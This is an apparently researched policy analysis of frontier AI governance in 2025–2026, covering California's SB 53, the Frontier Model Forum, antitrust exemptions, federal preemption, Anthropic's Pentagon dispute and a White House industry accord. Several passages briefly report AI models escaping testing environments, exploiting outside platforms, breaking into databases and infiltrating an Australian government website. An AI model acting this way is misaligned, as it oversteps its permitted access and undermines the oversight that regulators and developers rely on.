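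The best argument for this arrangement is that nobody yet knows the right thresholds. A number or test written into law in 2025 might already be obsolete, and amending a statute is slow. Companies can update their documents as they learn, and officials can compare several approaches before choosing one. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Scott Singer was the other lead writer of the experts' report, so he was assessing a law built on his own advice. The approach also appeals to people who distrust regulation. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving room to experiment, but warns that its value will depend on how the state carries it out.

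Anthropic also argued in its letter that without a law, competition would push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A law would let a careful company know that its rivals had to publish too. This is a real benefit, but it protects disclosure better than safety. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its firm pledge to pause, and nothing in the law prevented it from doing so.

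One argument against the law is that a company can reduce its legal duty by promising less in its framework. Another is that outside researchers have no way under the law to see what a company redacts, although the company must explain its redactions and keep the full text for five years.

Critics of self-written rules can also object that, under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety rules and does most of the checking on whether it follows them. A bank regulator, by contrast, decides how much capital a bank needs and then checks whether the bank has it. If the thresholds in a developer's rules are too high, the company could comply fully and still cause a disaster.

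These objections are strong against SB 53 as a permanent system, but less so as a first step. Before 2026, a developer could abandon its policy without telling anyone and risk only bad publicity. Now a large developer must publish a framework, explain changes to it and make no false statements about its compliance. This will lead to stricter rules only if officials collect the evidence and legislators use it.

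### The first year

The public has seen little of that evidence so far, so state officials have probably learned more from the law than anyone else. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General don't have to publish summaries of incident and whistleblower reports until January 2027. The summaries will be anonymous and combined, so readers won't learn which developer had which incident.

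*Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi and twelve co-authors published on 10 November 2026, is the most detailed assessment of how SB 53 should work in practice. They call the law a critical first step and report that risks that were hypothetical when it passed have since been documented, as models have found unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. They consider some basic questions unresolved, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should rank incident reports by urgency. In their view, California would also need more people able to evaluate models, fuller reports on serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates its own development.

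This field is small, and the same people move between the bodies that design the rules, implement them, fund the researchers and have to comply. Among the contributors, Michael Chen has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Two other authors moved to the funder Coefficient Giving, and Conrad Stosz works for Transluce. Dean Ball, one of the advisers, is now at OpenAI. These moves give California an official who knows the law in detail, but they also make it harder to find an assessment by people with no stake in the approach.

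In October, AEI counted three states with laws of this kind. New York and Illinois could see California's law before they settled their own, so the count is some evidence that the approach is practical. It isn't evidence that the approach reduces risk, since a state can copy a law just because it is easy to pass.

### From company thresholds to state standards

California has since begun to restore some of what legislators cut in 2025. In 2026 Newsom signed two bills on who checks developers' claims. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system of independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the committee that had added audits to SB 53. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to implement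 both laws quickly.

If developers choose and pay the private verifiers who check them, strict verifiers could lose business to lenient ones. A state register of auditors helps only if the state is willing to remove auditors from it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, argues in its proposals for federal law that the government must approve any private assessor and always keep its own power to act when one fails.

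The recommendations Newsom released on 18 November go further. According to Random Lengths News, they call for state baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and release. Companies would also have to report more kinds of incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

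Several of these ideas resemble parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. In an analysis covering the period up to June 2026, CSIS had concluded that mandatory shutdown powers had lost support. The incidents of that summer seem to have revived the idea. Newsom's office justified the proposals by citing dozens of recent cases in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, as well as the companies' push to have AI build new AI.

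The four expert advisers were also different: Jason Goldman, a former White House digital officer who had worked at Google and Twitter; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and the design of regulation; Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. None of them was listed as working for a developer. There was some continuity, since Hadfield had reviewed the draft of the 2025 report.

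Under state baseline standards, a developer could still write its own framework, as it does under SB 53, but officials could say that its thresholds were too high or its tests too weak. To do that, the state would need staff who could defend a threshold against a company that knows its models far better. The legislature would also have to act, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any resulting bill. Federal attempts to override state laws could stop the plan.

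Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would legislate requirements for frontier AI companies that want to operate there, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). As in California, companies would have to publish safety frameworks. They would also have to manage serious risks, maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and adapt to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the country's AI Safety Institute.

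The government announced the plan on the day it released a review of how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government health website. Each of the six duties matches a recommendation that a parliamentary committee made in October. The government has not yet said which companies it means, how fast "rapidly" is or how large the penalties will be. Nor has it decided whether information that a company volunteers about an incident could later be used to punish it. Companies would have a reason to stay silent if it could, but might report early to protect themselves if it couldn't.

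## The Frontier Model Forum between industry and government

A company that is afraid to report a weakness in its model to a regulator may still be willing to tell its competitors. Six American developers can share such weaknesses with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they fund. The Forum also explains the developers' safety methods to officials. It may therefore be what the political scientist David Guston called a boundary organisation, a body that works between two social worlds and answers to both.

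### Guston's criteria

Guston set out three criteria for a boundary organisation in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2001). It gives people the chance, and sometimes a reason, to make and use boundary objects, such as the museum specimens that trappers and zoologists both handled. It involves people from both sides and professionals who mediate between them. It is also separately accountable to each side.

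One of Guston's own cases, in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science* (1999), is the technology transfer office of the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. In the 1980s Congress wanted proof that public laboratories were producing useful inventions, but politicians couldn't judge the science themselves. The office's specialists helped the agency's scientists patent discoveries and license them to companies. A patent could bring a scientist royalties, and it gave Congress a result it could count. Either side would have noticed if the office had served only the other. Guston argued that the office kept relations between the two sides stable by working successfully for both.

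### What the Forum is

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. A member must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This standard rises as widely used models improve, unlike California's fixed compute threshold.

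The Forum's three mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. It concentrates on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so its work addresses the safety community's concerns more than bias or discrimination.

Member fees pay for this work. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in the next. The board has six members, one from each company. Four have titles in policy or external affairs, such as head of global affairs at Anthropic and head of national security policy at OpenAI. None has a research title.

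The Frontier Model Forum is registered under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for business leagues, which are allowed to lobby, but the Forum has a policy against lobbying. In a 2024 update, it described its goal as "to inform and educate, not to lobby".

That policy still lets the Forum tell Congress what its members would prefer, because US law doesn't normally treat invited testimony or a reply to a public request as lobbying. The Forum answered the US government's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan in March 2025. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026. He promised not to advocate specific measures, but he also advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information, one of which the Forum runs, "rather than creating entirely new channels" (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

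### Reports, grants and warnings

The Forum's publications mostly explain how to carry out the safety frameworks that its members had promised in Seoul. Four technical reports cover capability tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment. A shorter brief from March 2025 addresses the risk that a detailed report on biological testing could help a weapon-maker as well as a regulator. It sorts test information into three tiers, for the public, trusted experts and the company alone. The tiers reflect the member companies' preliminary thinking about what to disclose.

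The AI Safety Fund pays for research outside the companies. The four founding developers and several philanthropic donors, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, set it up in October 2023. The Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) puts the fund at more than $10 million, while the Forum's annual report puts it at $12 million. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025.

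One grant went to SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that is now reviewing part of Anthropic's risk report. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about problems in practical work with viruses. Some include original photographs and micrographs. The questions are closer than textbook questions to what a weapon-maker would need help with.

The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, administered the fund at first, and in 2024 the Forum stressed that this administration was independent. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum's board consists of developers' employees, so they now oversee a fund meant to support independent tests of developers' models. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks in safety research.

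The information-sharing agreement dates from March 2025 and took the members' experts and lawyers a year to prepare. It covers weaknesses in models, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, a company that discovers a new jailbreak can pass it on so other members can test their safeguards against it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to improve their models. It gave no figures or individual cases, so outsiders can't tell how often a warning led a company to change anything. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement isn't public and that it is unclear how anyone would enforce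 it.

This is more than some people expected. When the Forum was founded, Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner told ITPro that "diehard competitors" had practically no chance of agreeing on a useful common solution and getting it adopted everywhere, in both open and closed models. ITPro's *Big Tech AI alliance has ‘almost zero’ chance of achieving goals* also noted that Meta and Amazon's cloud business were missing. Both companies have since joined, and the competitors do share sensitive information. But Litan was right about universal adoption. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members, and Anthropic and OpenAI still use risk levels that outsiders can't compare. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the published frameworks also suggest that good practices spread slowly.

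In the same article, Kate Devlin of King's College London welcomed the Forum in principle but warned against conflicts of interest in examining AI's effects on the world. The change in the fund's management has made that concern more serious.

### Why competitors need a go-between

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a warning about a jailbreak doesn't harm competition, but companies that meet to discuss one could end up discussing release dates or prices. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argued that companies risk breaking this law if they share safety information directly, so a government or private body has to act as an intermediary. An intermediary can set the agenda, have lawyers check what the companies share, and keep commercial plans out of the discussion.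 But companies can also collude through an intermediary such as a trade association, and using one doesn't make an illegal agreement legal.

The federal antitrust agencies addressed a similar problem in 2014, when they advised that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats if they left out prices, costs and business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model but says it doesn't necessarily settle whether AI companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Most of what the Forum's members share resembles the information about cyber threats. Dangerous capabilities are a harder case, because a company that warns its rivals about what an unreleased model can do also reveals how advanced the model is. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share.

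#### The exemptions proposed in 2026

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

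The bill had not become law by 1 December. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a July vote to open the Senate's debate on it had failed, and Lau and colleagues describe legislators still trying to add rules on chip exports in late November. It is unclear whether the final text will include the antitrust clause.

In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had also approached Congress and regulators about an exemption that would let them slow development together. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to coordinate on safety. Both accounts can be true, because sharing safety methods is legally much easier than agreeing to hold back products.

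Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat-digging", an attempt by the companies to keep out challengers. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate cooperation on safety was already legal. Most of the unnamed antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. The Justice Department can already issue a business review letter telling companies whether it would challenge a planned arrangement.

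One of those experts cited a Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. In 1978 the court rejected public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. Courts could reject the same defense from developers who agreed to slow down together. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a lawsuit accusing leading developers of coordinating to slow the technology.

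The narrow exemption would therefore change less than it seems to. The Forum's members have exchanged much the same kinds of information without it since 2025, though it might make their lawyers less cautious and let companies share directly. The law is a much greater obstacle to a joint slowdown than to information sharing, and the Forum can't remove that obstacle.

### Does the Forum meet Guston's criteria?

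The Forum meets the criterion about boundary objects fairly well. Developers can use the virology test to judge whether a model is near a threshold, and regulators and academics can use the same questions for their own purposes. The Forum's reports also give companies and officials a common vocabulary for safety frameworks. But the Forum exaggerates when it claims a "key role in pioneering" the frameworks, since ARC Evals and Anthropic had worked out the basic design by September 2023, when the Forum was two months old.

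Government use of the Forum's writing is harder to show. No law or government standard clearly copies a passage from one of its reports. The website of NIST, the US standards agency, has a document that sets out the Forum's three categories of shared information alongside incident reporting and incident response. A May brief by the Frontier Model Forum (2026) covers the same subjects, so the Forum may have written the document itself. Its presence on the website shows that the Forum's text reached NIST, but not that NIST adopted it.

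California's SB 53 calls the document it requires a "frontier AI framework". The Forum uses the same term, which is weak evidence that one influenced the other. The Forum still wrote of "frontier AI safety frameworks" in February 2025, but it had dropped "safety" by its annual report that December, after SB 53 had become law. The Forum might have followed California, or California might have picked up the shorter term from the Forum's other publications. Both might also have been responding to the political mood that year, when the British and American testing institutes removed "safety" from their names.

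The Forum only partly meets the criterion about participation. Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution think tank, is a professional mediator in Guston's sense. The Forum invites government and academic specialists to workshops, and it joined the US AI Safety Institute's consortium as a founding member. Its panel on safety frameworks in Paris in February 2025 included Joslyn Barnhart, a lead author on the 2023 frontier paper, and Chris Painter of METR. Outsiders contribute at the Forum's invitation, but no official or independent researcher sits on its board, and only the companies make its decisions.

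The Forum fails the criterion of accountability to both sides. Its members fund it, supply its board and can change its priorities. Congress can question Meserole, but no public body appoints him, approves his budget or has a right to see what the companies share. The Forum does have a reason not to mislead officials, since it is arguably useful to its members only while officials trust it. But officials who lost trust could only stop listening, whereas in Guston's case Congress could change the law or the budget under which the patent office worked.

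### Trade association, standards body or safety institute

The Forum is a trade association in its legal form, income and board, but its activities are less typical of one. Trade associations usually lobby openly and cover any issue that affects their members' profits. Developers have other associations for that, including those that fought SB 53.

The Forum contributes to standards but isn't a standards body. It writes up what its members and invited experts consider good practice, whereas a formal standards committee lets a wide range of interested parties take part and has rules for handling objections. Meserole's testimony cites a separate project, run by the American information technology standards committee INCITS, to turn safety frameworks into a formal standard. If that project succeeds, people outside the member companies will have a better chance to challenge the text.

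The most flattering comparison for the Forum is with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American electricity companies founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams inspect and grade members' plants, and a bad grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of other chief executives and can raise the company's insurance costs. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the policy scholar Joseph Rees attributed much of the institute's success to this peer pressure, but also to the federal regulator, which could step in if a company ignored the institute.

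The Forum shares warnings, as the nuclear institute does, but doesn't inspect or grade its members, and it would find those practices hard to copy. Most nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies, so they could help each other without losing customers, whereas the Forum's members compete for the same customers. And until recently, no American regulator had the power over frontier models needed to back up a private inspector's criticism.

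Three of the Forum's members now want a body with more authority. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. By September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on the idea together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

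That authority answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, as well as to its industry. The developers hope to launch theirs by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would then do more than the Forum but have the same lack of accountability. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and asked who would write the rules and whose interests the rules would protect.

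## What happened to the coalition after the US policy change of 2025

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI want to launch their standards authority without government oversight, but in 2023 and 2024 the federal government was one of their partners. President Biden's staff got promises from the companies, his executive order made some of those promises compulsory, and a new institute in the Commerce Department tested models with the companies' consent.

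Each side gained from this. Developers got rules that resembled their existing practices, without licences or tests that a model had to pass. Safety researchers got a government office doing the kind of testing they had recommended. Officials got information that only the companies had, without waiting for Congress. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) also offered something to other groups, since its 36 pages in the Federal Register covered civil rights, workers and consumers as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

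The partners shared some fear of severe harm from AI, but they had put almost none of their arrangement into statute. It depended on promises and an executive order, and a new president could revoke that order with one of his own.

### The federal withdrawal

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which required agencies to review what they had done under the old order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy. In it he credited America's lead in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit, and said that keeping the lead required systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". That concern applies much more to the civil rights parts of Biden's order than to its reporting rules for dangerous models, but the revocation ended both.

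Vice President Vance gave other reasons at the Paris AI summit on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future "by hand-wringing about safety". In his view, heavy regulation would deter innovators and favour established companies. The summit followed those at Bletchley and Seoul, but neither the American nor the British government signed its declaration.

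In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the testing institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The institute kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Lutnick also wanted it to assess foreign models and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

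The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July, called for fewer regulations and proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome laws. But it also assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and it backed research on interpretability and control, which safety researchers had promoted for years. The administration had dropped the word "safety" and the legal duties, but it continued the work that it could treat as security.

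### The attempt to override state laws

In the summer of 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA, which represents technology companies, estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

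Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws, and cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts. He argued that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, that some states make developers build ideological bias into their models, and that state laws can reach beyond state borders. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties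 group, replied each time that the executive branch has no power to override state laws.

In Utah, the White House had more success with political pressure than with legal arguments. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had written a bill with much the same thresholds and reporting deadline as California's. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia has since beaten a sitting senator in a primary and plans to reintroduce the bill.

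Colorado also retreated from its 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. California and New York kept their frontier laws, and Illinois added one. These laws may have withstood federal pressure better because they were based on the safety community's concerns rather than the ethics camp's. Two other explanations are at least as plausible: Colorado's law was harder for ordinary businesses to follow, and California is large enough to defy Washington.

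In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that their plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The same month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of California's law.

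After the Democrats' victory in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own. She also wants audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

A federal floor would protect what safety groups have won in the states, but it might leave companies with the variety of rules they complain about. Somebody would also have to decide when a state law is more protective, which is hard if one state requires faster incident reports and another requires stricter audits. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December at which CCIA's Matt Schruers said that overriding state laws was not an end in itself and that companies wanted a single national approach.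 Butler wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. If Congress did that, the two men could in principle support the same statute, although they would probably disagree about how strict it should be.

### Developers take sides

The industry funded opposing sides of the override dispute. Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025, campaigns for a single national standard and against candidates who favour strict state laws. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main donors were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and, as individuals, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. An early target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta funded separate committees for state elections.

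On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who want AI safeguards. That was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had already raised.

These sums are evidence of a real division, but not a neat one between companies. In June 2026 OpenAI listed three state laws as building blocks for federal rules, although its president had helped fund a campaign against the sponsor of one of them. The donors were also fighting over who should write binding law. A donor could oppose a state statute and still want models tested, and most of the companies involved kept testing theirs.

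### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, but refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", arguing that a private supplier should not dictate how the military uses technology it has bought.

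Negotiations broke down, and on 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label officials had historically reserved for foreign adversaries (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). Military contractors were supposed to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which it said respected similar limits.

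Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. On 27 August she made the block permanent, ruling for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had also proposed forcing it to supply its technology. He would have used the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to obtain developers' safety reports.

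A panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work that its contract allowed. The majority didn't doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but other agencies can still buy it.

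On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

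The two limits that Anthropic defended were restrictions on customers, not thresholds in its scaling policy. The case still matters for the coalition because every voluntary arrangement since 2023 was based on the assumption that the government wants companies to restrain their models. If the designation stands, a developer that sells to the Pentagon has a reason to write fewer restrictions. That same month, Anthropic had also weakened its pledge to pause, citing competition, so it was more willing to make sacrifices for some promises than for others.

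### Testing returns as national security

The administration's interest in frontier testing revived after Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public because it was so good at cyberattacks. Anthropic also set up Project Glasswing, a $100 million coalition to prepare defenders. White House officials then drafted an order under which developers could give the government such models up to 90 days before release. Participation would be voluntary, and the draft expressly ruled out licences and penalties.

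Even so, the White House cancelled the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. According to *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026), David Sacks had called with Silicon Valley's objections. Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had previously accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Trump said the order "gets in the way" and pointed to America's lead over China. Lee concluded on 29 May that federal AI safety regulation was "on indefinite hold".

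Four days later, Trump signed a revised version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The opening paragraph attributes America's lead to the talent in its AI industry and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, who use early access to protect critical infrastructure. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

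CAISI had already inherited agreements to test frontier models before deployment, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) overlooks when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with such testing. The order did bring in a new and more secretive participant, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications. The NSA runs classified benchmarks, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

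Officials presented the detailed scheme to a small group of companies on 4 August and do not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together its main terms from people familiar with it and from other reports. The scheme covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, though nobody seems to have clearly defined either phrase. It appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download. It would therefore miss the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, and small American developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. The scheme would reportedly limit employees' access to their company's model during the review, and so would affect internal use, which most earlier proposals ignored.

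The secrecy annoyed people who agree on little else. Americans for Responsible Innovation said a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work where people could question it. They have good reason to complain, because people without clearance can't argue that a classified benchmark is too high, as anyone could with Biden's public compute threshold. Officials have a reason to hide detailed tests of cyberattacks, which might help attackers, but the reason for keeping the definitions and procedures secret is less clear.

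### One accord with two names

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page document. Trump posted it online as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The two names have made it look like two agreements. Amodei signed for Anthropic four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company, and Brockman signed for OpenAI.

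Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed

The signatories also agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*,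 Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path to self-regulation but thought it left other questions open.

One such question is what a company must do if an auditor finds a model too dangerous. In Seoul, companies had accepted thresholds and promised to hold back dangerous models. The four layers include neither the thresholds nor the promise, though they are more specific about who should check a company's work.

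The White House has since added deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of the month, and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders will be able to check some of this, such as whether a company has appointed an auditor. But the companies will choose their own auditors, and the reported terms don't cover publishing their findings.

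### Collapse, split or move?

Developers and safety researchers kept working together after Washington lost interest. Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access in late 2026 than they had in 2024. Only the federal government's legal role collapsed. The compulsory reports on training ended in January 2025, and the administration has replaced them only with voluntary schemes.

The developers split politically. Their leaders and investors paid for opposing campaigns, and the Pentagon treated one developer as a security threat. But six companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, then signed the same accord, so they still agree on a good deal of practice. The old federal partnership split more sharply. The June order had the government working with the developers again, with the NSA as its tester, but left out most of the safety community.

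The third account, that the coalition moved to the states and the EU, fits the dates of the EU's code and SB 53, both from the second half of 2025. But "moved" suggests that federal withdrawal caused these efforts, and both were under way before Trump took office. California's legislators had passed SB 1047 in 2024, and the EU's working groups had started that autumn. Federal withdrawal did make the resulting laws matter more. Utah shows a limit to working through the states, since the White House helped stop a frontier bill there even though its own party controls the state.

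It seems that the developers split over who should make binding law, while most of the practices they shared with safety researchers survived under other authorities.

### What survived without federal support

| Practice | Its support in 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | The Seoul promise | Compulsory for large developers in California; the EU also requires frameworks, but not full publication |
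| The 10^26 compute threshold | Biden's order | California's law, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced |
| Reports to the federal government on training | Biden's order | Ended |
| Government testing before release | Agreements with developers | Voluntary, with classified benchmarks and unpublished rules |
| Access for outside evaluators | Developers' consent | Still developers' consent, with a promise of auditors in the accord |

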